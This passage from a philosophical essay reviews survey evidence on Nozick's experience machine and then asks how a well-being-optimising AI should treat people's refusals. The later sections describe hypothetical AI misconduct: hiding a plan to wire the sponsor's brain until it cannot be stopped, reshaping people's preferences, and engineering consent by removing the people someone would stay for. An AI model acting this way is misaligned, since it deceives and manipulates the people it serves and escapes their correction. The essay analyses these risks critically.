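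The 2024 abstract reports the paid choices but not how they relate to these answers. Comparing the two would be useful because the same people would answer both kinds of question. If people refuse to plug in because they believe that unnoticed facts affect well-being, they should pay more for Alex's originals, when he will never know, than people who would plug in. If they don't, they probably refuse for another reason, such as fear of the machine or attachment to family.

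But even a strong belief in the value of reality might produce only a weak correlation. A participant who cares about both truth and pleasure could pay for Alex's notes and still enter the machine, because it offers far more pleasure than a few dollars can buy. A hedonist might pay nothing for the notes but refuse the machine because her children need her. The question includes no instruction to ignore them and no length of stay, and its phrase "despite not being real" may encourage people to refuse.

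### Choosing for others

Arrieta and Bolte's conclusion depends on their stated assumption that participants choose for others as they would for themselves. Weijers's surveys give some reason to doubt this, since students were more likely to choose the machine for a stranger than for themselves. If people care less about a stranger's contact with reality than about their own, the experiment underestimates how many think unnoticed facts matter in their own lives.

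People may also rely on their own tastes when they choose for someone else. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) presents experiments in which one person can intervene in another's choice. In its model, the intervener gives weight φ to her own preference and the remaining weight to her belief about what choosers prefer. Suppose she likes option *x*, thinks that only 30% of choosers do, and has a φ of 0.4. Giving them *x* is then worth 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58 to her, and giving them the alternative is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If she had to give everyone the same option, she would pick *x*, although she believes most people don't want it. She would rather let them choose for themselves, which is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 to her, but Arrieta and Bolte's participants can't leave the choice to Alex. In the *Knowledge and Freedom* experiments, people's own preferences predicted their interventions better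 than their beliefs about others did.

Arrieta and Bolte reduce this problem by telling participants what Alex prefers, but they can't remove it, because participants still have to judge how much the originals are worth to him. A participant who would treasure a note from a famous economist may set a higher price than one who finds autographs silly.

More generally, these choices show what the chooser wants for the other person, not what that person wants for himself. *I Choose For You* (2026), which compares two methods of measuring such preferences, distinguishes the chooser ("ME") from the recipient ("OTHER") and measures ME's preferences. Similarly, the 71% reflects the participants' views about Alex's welfare, and Alex might disagree.

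Researchers could partly test whether people choose for Alex as they would for themselves. People can choose for themselves when they will find out which notes they have, so in that case the same participants could price both their own books and Alex's. If the two prices were close, we would have more reason to trust their choices for Alex when he can't choose for himself.

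## Whether the refusals express a stable value

When people give different answers to different versions of the machine, they may have no settled view about reality. Or they may have a settled view and be responding to a different offer. To tell which, we need to separate four ways in which a person's answer can be stable:

- **Across wordings.** She gives the same answer to two versions that differ only in details that shouldn't matter.
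- **Across time.** She gives the same answer to the same version next month or in ten years.
- **Under reflection.** She keeps her answer after hearing objections and comparing it with her answers to other versions.
- **When something is at stake.** She would act on her answer if she had to live with the result.

Researchers have mostly studied how wording affects people's answers. De Brigard and Weijers each asked their students only once, and Weijers excluded anyone who had answered an earlier version, so we can't tell from their surveys whether any individual's answer lasts. Weijers got similar results when he ran his half-and-half version in two successive years, but the percentages could stay the same even if individuals changed their minds.

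Nobody can offer participants a real machine, so we have no direct evidence about what people would do if they had to live with their choice. Arrieta and Bolte's paid choices have real consequences, but the stakes are only a few dollars of someone else's money. People may also answer differently when a choice feels more real. A contributor to the discussion under a 2020s article on philosophers' intuitions mentions research by Kathryn Francis, who presented moral dilemmas in virtual reality and found people more willing to sacrifice one person's life.

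The surveys show little about differences between cultures. According to Buscicchi's encyclopedia entry on Nozick's machine, Inglis's study was the first at a Chinese university. But she asked about a future of pure pleasure for everyone, so we can't compare her 5.3% with American or New Zealand students' answers to other questions. Buscicchi thinks thought experiments probably count as evidence only for a particular place and period, since technology and culture may change how people respond. But even if most people were willing to plug in fifty years from now, they might value reality as much as Nozick's readers did and just find the machine less frightening.

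### What a gap between groups can show

Suppose eight of ten students choose reality after reading Nozick's version, and five of ten other students choose reality after reading a reversed version. These results don't show that any student contradicted themselves, because each student answered only one of the two questions.

The two groups may answer differently because their members have different preferences. Perhaps eight students in the first group and five in the second would choose reality in either version, and nobody's answer would change with the version. Randomly assigning many people to the two versions makes this explanation unlikely, but it remains a serious possibility when we compare De Brigard's students with Weijers's.

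Suppose the two groups are alike. If the first ten students had also read the reversed version, five of them would have chosen reality, so at least three would have changed their answer. As many as seven might have changed, if five switched from reality to the machine and two switched the other way. Equal percentages wouldn't prove that people's answers are stable either. If five out of ten chose reality in each version, it could be a different five each time.

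Even a student who would change her answer could be consistent. She might refuse to enter the machine because she wants to stay with her husband, and refuse to leave it because she would wake up in prison. To show that she is inconsistent, we would need her own answers to two versions that don't differ in any way she thinks is important.

### Philosophers and laypeople answer several versions

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2019) compared how philosophers and laypeople respond to several versions of the thought experiment. Buscicchi reports that the philosophers gave inconsistent answers and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. Inconsistency in the same person's answers is better evidence about individuals than a gap between groups, but it doesn't show whether the people who changed their answers had a good reason.

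Löhr mentions earlier research in which some people rejected the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. These answers conflict if contact with reality is equally good for everyone and the stranger's situation is like their own. A reviewer suggested that participants might imagine a stranger with little chance of a pleasant life. Löhr replied that the scenario describes a typical person who isn't suffering, so anyone who imagines otherwise has misread it. This answers the reviewer, but participants may still have been guessing what the stranger wants.

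Löhr also examined the reasons people gave. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople showed imaginative failures, meaning that they rejected part of the scenario or added to it. The philosophers did no better than the laypeople, although philosophers are supposed to be good at accepting the terms of a thought experiment.

These percentages depend on how he sorted the answers, which he accepted was somewhat crude. He grouped people who rejected a stipulation with people who imagined too much, because he only wanted to know whether they gave the sort of reason expected from an expert. He thought "girlfriend would be sad" was clearly not that sort of reason. But if some of the philosophers who mentioned their families were thinking of their own loss, 46% is too high.

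Someone asked about several versions may also notice the similarity and repeat her first answer to seem consistent. Philosophers are probably more likely to notice, which could explain their slight advantage. But some participants changed their answers even with the other versions fresh in their minds, so seeing the versions together evidently doesn't make everyone answer consistently.

### What philosophers said in 2020

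PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked philosophers in 2020 whether they would enter the experience machine. According to its *Survey Results*, 76.9% of the 1,642 who answered chose or leaned towards "no", 13.3% chose or leaned towards "yes", and 9.8% gave some other answer. Without the other answers, 85% would refuse, about the same as the 84% of Weijers's students who refused Nozick's version.

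The philosophers didn't all have the same machine in mind. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that the machine has many versions and that they left readers to fill in the details. One philosopher may have imagined leaving her children behind, while another may have imagined a machine the whole family could enter. So the result can't show whether philosophers' answers are stable across wordings. Bourget and Chalmers also wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational. They chose "would you enter?" because Nozick had asked it, although neither question is directly about well-being.

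Imaginative failures could explain the whole majority against plugging in only if they were far more common among philosophers than Löhr found. About 1,262 philosophers said no and 219 said yes. If 46% of those who said no had irrelevant reasons, as in Löhr's study, about 680 would remain, still three times as many as those who said yes. This is a rough check, because the philosophers in Löhr's study may differ from those surveyed, and some of those who said yes must have had irrelevant reasons too.

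The survey can't show whether philosophers have changed their minds about the machine, because the question was new in 2020. Even if a later survey finds the same percentages, we would need to follow individual philosophers to know whether they kept their views.

### The expertise defence

Philosophers who distrust surveys of laypeople often appeal to the expertise defence, which holds that trained philosophers judge thought experiments better than other people do, just as mathematicians are better judges of proofs. If so, laypeople's mistakes tell us little about philosophers' intuitions. But the defence works only if philosophers are less influenced by irrelevant factors than laypeople are, and don't merely answer differently.

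Löhr's results count against this defence for the experience machine. Buscicchi also describes a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman on the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The order of the cases and whether they were described in terms of gains or losses influenced philosophers as much as other academics. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or had a stable opinion about it, were influenced just as much. Making participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other versions of the problem did not reduce these effects. A short period of reflection may therefore do little to steady people's answers about the experience machine, although the two cases may work differently.

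Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found more mixed results when they tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, a shark is heading for five swimmers. Carl can save them by making a noise that draws the shark towards him, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Some participants rated whether Carl should make a noise "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others were told it would result in "the fisherman being killed". The wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers.

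Philosophers did worse on a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where the wording significantly influenced both groups. Across all five stories, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers can hope for a piecemeal defence at most. Experiments might show that philosophers are better at ignoring a particular irrelevant factor in particular circumstances, but philosophers can't predict which factors without those experiments. The disease problem counts against the experience machine being such a case, because loss aversion is one of the explanations for why people stay in the life they have.

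Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the standard methods of ethics against such evidence and argues that expertise with thought experiments depends on how people consider them. This seems the most promising reply. Philosophers don't usually treat their first reaction to a case as final. Crisp, for example, admitted that most of us recoil from the hedonist's verdict on two lives that feel the same, but defended hedonism anyway. A philosopher may be good at working out what an intuition implies, and when to give it up, without having better intuitions than other people. But this version of the defence doesn't give the 77% much special authority, since PhilPapers collected the philosophers' answers and not their arguments.

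Philosophers may have a bias that laypeople lack because, as Buscicchi points out, they learn from textbooks that one should refuse the machine. They know the case well, since only 143 of the 1,785 philosophers in the PhilPapers survey skipped the question or were too unfamiliar with it to answer, compared with 714 for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. Their answers may therefore be stable partly because they have learned the accepted answer.

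Buscicchi also argues that in a democratic culture, any group that claims special authority has to prove that it deserves it. This argument is less persuasive, because people can have equal rights without being equally good at judging thought experiments. We should decide whether some people are better at it by looking at how well they judge.

### Stable values and changing offers

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, suggests that both sides have misunderstood people's answers. Nozick's followers think people who refuse the machine have an intuition that reality is good for them, and hedonists reply that this intuition isn't widespread. Stevenson thinks people are instead calculating what they would gain and lose. This helps explain why people disagree and why they choose differently in different versions of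 the thought experiment.

His account divides well-being in two, much as Kagan did with the deceived businessman. One part is how well the person is doing, which depends on her experience, and the other is how well her life is going. The machine can improve how well she is doing while making her life go worse.

Dana, whose scores illustrated Rowland's view, chooses this way. Her choice changes even though she always gives a real life 15 extra points. She picks reality when the two lives are equally pleasant and the machine when reality means prison.

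This explains De Brigard's prison version well, since the offer did change there. But it doesn't fully separate people's answers from their values, because Dana can't calculate without some idea of how much reality is worth to her. Her choices are still evidence about her values, if less direct than Nozick supposed. The explanation works less well when the wording changes but the gains and losses don't. If someone answers differently only because a description mentions losses instead of gains, the change is a framing effect rather than the result of a sensible calculation.

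Stevenson is also concerned that the studies by De Brigard and Weijers gave participants only two options. They couldn't tick "I don't know" or report how hard the choice was, although some could have written this in their explanations. Suppose 30% of people are sure they want reality, 30% are sure they want the machine, and the other 40% can't decide and so stay where they are. Then 70% would choose reality in Nozick's version and only 30% in the reversed one. It would look as if hardly anyone had firm values, although most people did. Researchers could check this by asking people how confident they are and seeing whether the confident ones also change their answers.

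### Is attachment to one's present life a bias?

Some people may firmly prefer whichever life they are living, even after thinking about both versions. Their preference would be stable, but it would be for their own life rather than for reality. Whether we should call this a bias is perhaps the hardest question about the reversed machine.

Weijers and Buscicchi both attribute the refusals to status quo bias, and Buscicchi adds that people may feel more in control if they keep the sort of life they know. He argues that a result is good evidence for a hypothesis only if it is consistent with no other hypothesis. By that standard, the refusals aren't good evidence that reality is valuable, because status quo bias could also produce them.

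This standard is too strict. A wet street is evidence of rain even though a burst pipe could also have made it wet. The standard would also undermine Buscicchi's own conclusion, because people who stay in De Brigard's machine may do so out of a reasonable attachment to their lives rather than bias.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of attachment in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if we could replace it with something a little better. Someone who would burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one cares about having as much value as possible, but doesn't seem to care about the painting. Cohen also thought we can reasonably treasure a thing because of its connection with us. His example was an eraser he had used for decades and didn't want to exchange for a new one. He did not think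 we must always keep what exists, so his view allows a person to leave a life that is going badly.

Cohen's argument is most convincing for relationships. A father wouldn't trade his daughter for a cleverer and more affectionate child, and we would think badly of him if he did. Weijers's 2018 machine offers a similar trade, replacing the people you love with "enhanced versions" of them. This is an improvement if only the quality of your experience matters, but if you love those particular people, you would lose them, and it isn't irrational to refuse.

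The opposing argument is that you would have defended any life you happened to be in. Imagine that a coin toss at birth decides whether Helen grows up in reality or in a machine. Either way, she later refuses to switch and says that nothing could replace her friends. We could have predicted her answer without knowing which life is better, so it does not seem to be evidence that either one is.

People also keep things they have no reason to value. Most of the Californian electricity customers with unreliable service preferred to keep it, though presumably not because they liked the power cuts. Some people who say they want to stay in their present life because of their friends may be rationalizing the same inertia.

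Cohen's supporters can reply that a preference isn't a mistake just because it depends on luck. If Helen had married someone else, she would have had different children and loved them instead, but she isn't wrong to love the children she has. This seems right, but it supports Helen's choice much more than it supports Nozick's argument. Helen can love her own children without believing that they are better than the ones she might have had, and she can stay in reality without believing that a real life is better for people than life in a machine. The more her refusal depends on attachment to what she already has, the weaker it is as evidence about the value of reality in general.

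Helen's two situations also differ in whether her friends are real. This matters because Cohen gives us a reason to keep things that are actually valuable. If she grows up in reality, her friends are people who would miss her. In De Brigard's machine, a program produces them, and if they have no minds, she has nobody to be loyal to. She might still treasure her memories and the life she has built, as Cohen treasured his eraser, but she has lost the strongest reason for staying. A hedonist who says that her attachment is equally reasonable in both cases because it feels the same is assuming that it doesn't matter whether her friends are real, which the thought experiment was meant to test.

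To find out how much of a person's refusal comes from attachment, we could first offer her Kawall's happier real life away from everyone she knows. Since both lives are real, she can't refuse in order to avoid an illusion. We could then offer her a machine that gives her the same happiness if she leaves the same people. If she would accept the new real life but not the machine, something about the machine bothers her besides losing those people. If she refuses both, we could raise the happiness in each offer until she accepts it, then repeat the test a year later to see whether the difference between the two amounts has lasted.

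## What an AI that optimises well-being should do with these answers

Nobody has yet had to act on people's answers about the experience machine, but a powerful AI system tasked with making people happy might have to, because pleasant simulated lives could be the most efficient way to do it. Its designers would need to decide how much a refusal should count, given that many people's answers change with the wording of the offer and the life they already have.

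### The satisfaction-maximising AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose final goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it can do this only in the ways the sponsor intended, such as giving helpful answers and making money. The sponsor becomes more satisfied as the AI improves. Eventually the AI works out that it could achieve its goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, and it may hide this plan until nobody can stop it.

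Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. The AI does what people asked, but in a way they didn't foresee and wouldn't want. In a passage quoted by IEET, a technology ethics institute, Bostrom says the AI may understand that the sponsor didn't mean electrodes. But its goal is to make the sponsor happy, and it has no goal of doing what the programmers meant.

One reader commenting on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, thinks the problem has a simple solution. An AI that can understand an instruction to make ten paperclips can also understand one to leave the rest of the world alone. Designers could likewise tell an AI to make people happy without putting anyone in a machine. That would protect people who don't want to enter but exclude everyone who does.

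Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) suggest in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure could use drugs or brain surgery to make every sensation as pleasant as possible. They compare this to plugging us all into Nozick's experience machines. The AI might not even simulate interesting lives, since it could make lying motionless on the ground feel just as good. Like Nozick, they infer from our dislike of such worlds that we value more than pleasure, and hedonists can give the same replies to them as to him.

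Replacing hedonism with a desire-satisfaction theory wouldn't remove the danger. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that an AI could satisfy people's desires more easily by changing the desires than by building a world that fulfils them, since one person's desires may be incoherent and different people's desires conflict. If everybody wanted only to lie quietly on the ground, the AI could satisfy them all. It could also remove a woman's wish for real friends before plugging her in, and the machine would then frustrate none of her desires.

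### Why satisfaction scores miss the loss

If an AI asked everyone to rate their day from 0 to 10, Lin's Adam and Bill would give the same score every evening, because their lives feel exactly the same although only Adam's is real. Collecting more ratings or scanning their brains wouldn't reveal the difference, because both measure only what the two men have in common. To learn whether people mind losing contact with reality, the AI would have to ask them before they enter the machine, or tell them afterwards that they are in it.

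Ordinary AI assistants already show a mild form of this problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Such cases were rare. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort people's beliefs.

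Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the conversation, but less often when they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted sending it.

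Ratings pick up harms that users notice, such as a message they regret, but can miss others, such as a new false belief, which people usually don't recognise as false. The comparison has limits, since people who leave ratings may be unusual, and they rated whole conversations that may have helped them in other ways. Unlike a person in Nozick's tank, users can also still discover their mistake, for example when a friend contradicts them.

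These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train AI systems. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, on 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers the model scored highest barely changed the share of harmful answers. Training an assistant with this model would probably not push it strongly towards harmful answers, but developers couldn't rely on the training to prevent them.

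### Four rules for the AI

Designers who reject simple satisfaction scores still have to choose a rule. Four candidates are:

- Maximise how satisfied people feel.
- Obey anyone who refuses.
- Correct people's answers for bias and act on the corrected answers.
- Never move anyone irreversibly without their informed consent.

Hedonists can make a serious case for maximising felt satisfaction. If they are right about well-being, an AI that leaves people outside the machine lets them suffer decades of avoidable grief and pain out of respect for a mistaken opinion. People's opinions about the machine also change when a researcher alters a few sentences, while a migraine hurts however anyone describes it, so hedonists can argue that the opinion should not count for more than the pain.

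Hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, not of what we may do to them. A doctor can believe that an operation would improve a patient's life and still have no right to perform it after the patient says no. Hedonists about well-being can accept this and reject the satisfaction-maximising AI. A weaker objection to that AI is that hedonism may be wrong, and nobody inside the machine could find out. Someone who is nearly certain of hedonism might still think the extra pleasure worth the risk.

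An AI can respect a person's refusal to enter the experience machine without settling whether contact with reality is part of well-being. A scientist who puts truth above her own happiness might refuse even though she agrees that she would be better off in the machine, and it would still be wrong to plug her in.

This rule is weak because whoever asks the question can influence the answer. Weijers's online participants, for example, accepted much more often when they read that their family and friends had already entered machines. An AI optimising for acceptance could look for the most persuasive circumstances without lying. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want. At the least, somebody other than the AI should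 write the question.

Correcting for bias can respect people's wishes. If a man refuses only because he thinks the machine will break down, he hasn't refused a reliable machine, and explaining his mistake respects his wishes better than obeying him would. Löhr found that such mistakes are common, even among philosophers.

But surveys show how groups respond, and the AI has to decide about individuals. Its designers would also have to decide what counts as a bias, including whether attachment to one's present life does. If refusals obstruct the AI's goal, it would have a reason to classify many of them as biased. It would be safer for the AI to use the research to ask each person a better question and then accept the answer.

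The reason to require informed consent before any irreversible move is that we are unsure about both well-being and people's answers, so we need to be able to correct mistakes. A person can agree in advance to forget, as patients do before some operations, so memory loss doesn't by itself make consent impossible. But it does make the machine hard to leave, because a person who doesn't know she is in one won't ask to get out, even if she is free to.

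This rule also has drawbacks. It doesn't help people in constant pain who can't consent, unless someone else may decide for them. It is also easy to evade in small steps. A company could make its virtual world slightly more absorbing each month. No single change would be irreversible, but after ten years some users might have nobody left in their lives outside it.

### A thousand people

Suppose an AI can offer machines to 1,000 adults who answer like those in Weijers's first online survey, so 420 are willing to enter and 580 are not. Assume for now that their answers express what they really want. The last two columns of the table show how many people end up with the worse life, first if only pleasure matters and then if a real life is always better.

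| Policy | Moved against their will | Kept out although willing | Worse life if only pleasure matters | Worse life if reality is always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in all | 580 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Plug in none | 0 | 420 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ask each | 0 | 0 | 580 | 420 |

If the AI plugs in everyone, it wrongs the 580 people who don't want to be plugged in, even if hedonism is true, because it overrides their decision about their own lives. If it plugs in nobody, it deprives the other 420 of something they want. If it asks each person, some may still get the worse life, but only because they chose it.

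Asking each person individually could separate couples, which the table doesn't show. If the 1,000 adults were 500 couples and partners' answers were unrelated, one partner would enter and the other would stay behind alone in about 244 couples. The real number would probably be lower, since partners often think alike. People are already free to leave their partners, so the risk of separation doesn't justify forbidding entry, but it is a reason to let couples discuss the offer before either partner answers.

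The AI could also take advantage of these departures. Once the 420 willing people have gone, it could ask the others again. If everyone then answered like the participants whose families had already left, 680 of the original 1,000 would accept, including at least 260 who first said no. Those who changed their minds would have consented, but partly because the AI had already taken away the people they wanted to stay for. An AI trying to fill its machines could get more people to accept by asking the most popular people first.

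Suppose that some answers are mistaken by the person's own standards because they come from influences the person would reject on reflection, such as a short depression that leads someone to accept. Suppose this is true of 20% of the refusals (116 of 580) and 10% of the acceptances (42 of 420). These shares are invented, though in the simple model of Nozick's and De Brigard's versions, about 23% of the refusals disappeared when neither option was the person's present life.

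On reflection, 494 people would then want to enter and 506 would not, so the majority against the machine almost disappears. This doesn't justify plugging everyone in, which would put 506 people where they don't want to be on reflection. Plugging in nobody would do the same to 494. If the AI asked each person and followed their answer, only 158 would end up where they don't want to be on reflection, even though the AI would act on every mistaken answer.

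If the AI tried to plug in only the 116 people who refused by mistake, it could also force in people who meant their refusal. Suppose it has a test that detects 80% of the mistaken refusals but also wrongly flags 20% of the 464 people who mean what they say. It would flag about 93 people from each group, so half of the people it forced into the machine would have had a firm, considered objection. If it instead asked the flagged people again with a clearer question, those flagged wrongly would lose a few minutes.

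The two kinds of mistake also differ in how long they last. Suppose everyone has 40 years to live and each year in the wrong life is equally bad. If the AI repeats its offer after five years and the 116 people who mistakenly refused then accept, they lose 116 × 5 = 580 years. The 42 people who mistakenly entered can't come back, so they lose 42 × 40 = 1,680 years. But if the AI never repeats the offer, the people who mistakenly refused lose 116 × 40 = 4,640 years, which is the larger loss.

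The irreversibility of entry therefore supports waiting periods and repeated offers more than a ban. If all 420 willing people had to wait a year, the 378 who are right about themselves would lose a total of 378 years of the life they want. If the wait led half of the other 42 to change their minds, it would save those 21 people a total of 840 years.

### Why approval after entry proves little

If the AI skipped the questions, plugged everyone in and later asked them whether they were happy with their lives, nearly all of them would say yes. They would say so whether or not the machine was right for them by their earlier standards, because they would have forgotten the choice.

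Suppose that before a woman enters, the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the machine suits her considered values. If 99% of people inside approve of their lives in either case, her approval leaves the chance at exactly 60%. If people remembered the choice, approval would be more informative. Say that 90% of those the machine suits would approve, and 50% of the rest. Her approval would then raise the chance to

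(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 73%.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AIs that change the preferences by which people judge them in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first step at −100 by his original preferences, but once converted he scores each later step at +100. The total is positive after three steps, so an AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him.

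Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI would keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, an AI introduced to people who had grown up in experience machines would keep them there. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

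Kanwal and Tran discuss one of the cautious proposals, which allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test. Plugging in a woman who wants to enter the machine might fail it, because reading Nozick could turn her against the machine, and those possible preferences are enough to block the action. The AI could end up keeping out all 420 people who want to enter.

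Kanwal and Tran's own approach sets several limits on how an AI may change people. One is that people should endorse the course of events, judging by the preferences they have at the end. A person in the machine would easily meet this condition. Another is that changes in people's values should be "epistemically grounded", which would presumably rule out a lifelong illusion. But a designer who adds this condition has already decided that true beliefs matter, and a hedonist would question that decision.

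The reason a person's preference changed can help an AI decide whether to follow it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. An AI has good reason to take a woman's new view seriously if she comes to favour the machine after thinking carefully about more information, but not if she favours her life inside it because the AI has erased her knowledge that she is in a machine.

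The AI could wake people up and ask whether they want to leave. But by then the machine would be their familiar life, and status quo bias would make them more likely to stay. If all 1,000 people answered like the students in De Brigard's second neutral version, 590 would stay, including at least 170 who had refused to enter. The AI could then truthfully report that most people chose to stay, even though most of the 1,000 had never agreed to enter.

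People inside the machine would still deserve the same protection as people outside. Someone who has learned the truth and wants to stay anyway shouldn't be forced out, even if she prefers the machine only because she is used to it. A second forced move would be a poor remedy for the first, though her decision to stay doesn't excuse whoever put her there without asking.

### Which contact people would lose

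When 580 people turn down a machine, they turn down a particular package. Weijers's machine isolates people and deceives them about nearly everything, and an AI could offer something less extreme. To know what someone is refusing, we need to ask at least four things about the life on offer:

- Are there other conscious people in it?
- Are the person's beliefs about the simulated world true?
- Are their beliefs about the world outside true?
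- Do they know that they are in a machine?

Suppose a man plugs into a machine and really learns Portuguese there, from a teacher who is plugged into the same world. Both know they are in a simulation. Now suppose there is no teacher, and the machine makes his gibberish sound fluent to him. Both versions are simulated, but he loses far more in the second. Someone who would hate to be fooled like this might happily take the real lessons.

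An AI that wanted to help the 580 people could therefore ask what they object to and change the offer. It could let those who would miss their friends enter a shared world with them, and let those who hate deception keep their memories. These machines might be less blissful, but people who know where they are can ask to leave. Their approval is also much better evidence that the machine suits them. For people who only want a rest from their lives, a visit of fixed length might be enough.

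### Learning what people want from their choices

People may struggle to explain what they value, so an AI might learn more by watching what they choose. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* by asking 267 American adults to choose between lotteries. Participants first made 13 choices and wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, then made 13 similar choices. The researchers gave one AI agent a participant's earlier choices and another the written instructions, and compared how well the two agents predicted the later choices.

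| What the AI agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

An agent given two well-chosen examples of a participant's earlier choices did as well as one given the participant's written instructions. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in writing the instructions, because when an AI wrote them based on a participant's choices, the agent got 73% right. Participants also had little idea which method worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which could easily be chance.

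This result gives designers a reason not to rely entirely on what people write about their values. It also supports Hewitt's suspicion that people who refuse the machine may explain their reasons badly. Ellis and Huang found that the more often people's lottery choices broke the standard rules of rational choice, the harder those people were to predict, especially from their instructions. People whose answers about the machine depend on the wording might also be harder to predict, but nobody has tested this.

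The method doesn't carry over well. Ellis and Huang could check each prediction against a real choice between similar lotteries, but nobody has ever really chosen whether to enter an experience machine, let alone repeatedly. The closest choices people make are much smaller, such as whether to ask a doctor for the whole truth. Predicting a choice also isn't the same as finding out what is good for someone. If a man refuses to plug in because of status quo bias, an AI could predict his refusal perfectly without learning whether plugging in would be good for him. Ellis and Huang leave open what an AI should do when people's words and choices conflict, for example because they give in to temptation.

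An AI that guessed people's answers about the machine with 74% accuracy would get 260 of the 1,000 people wrong. That may be acceptable for low-stakes decisions, but not for one that lasts a lifetime, particularly when the AI could just ask. Its predictions would be more useful for working out what to explain to each person, or which version of the machine to offer.

AI systems also differ in how they treat conflicting evidence. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of information and the two pointed to different choices, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If a woman has written that she never wants to live in an experience machine but spends every evening in a virtual world, an AI that relied on her habits might conclude that she would like to live in one. It should follow her written refusal, because on those evenings she knew where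 she was and could take off the headset.
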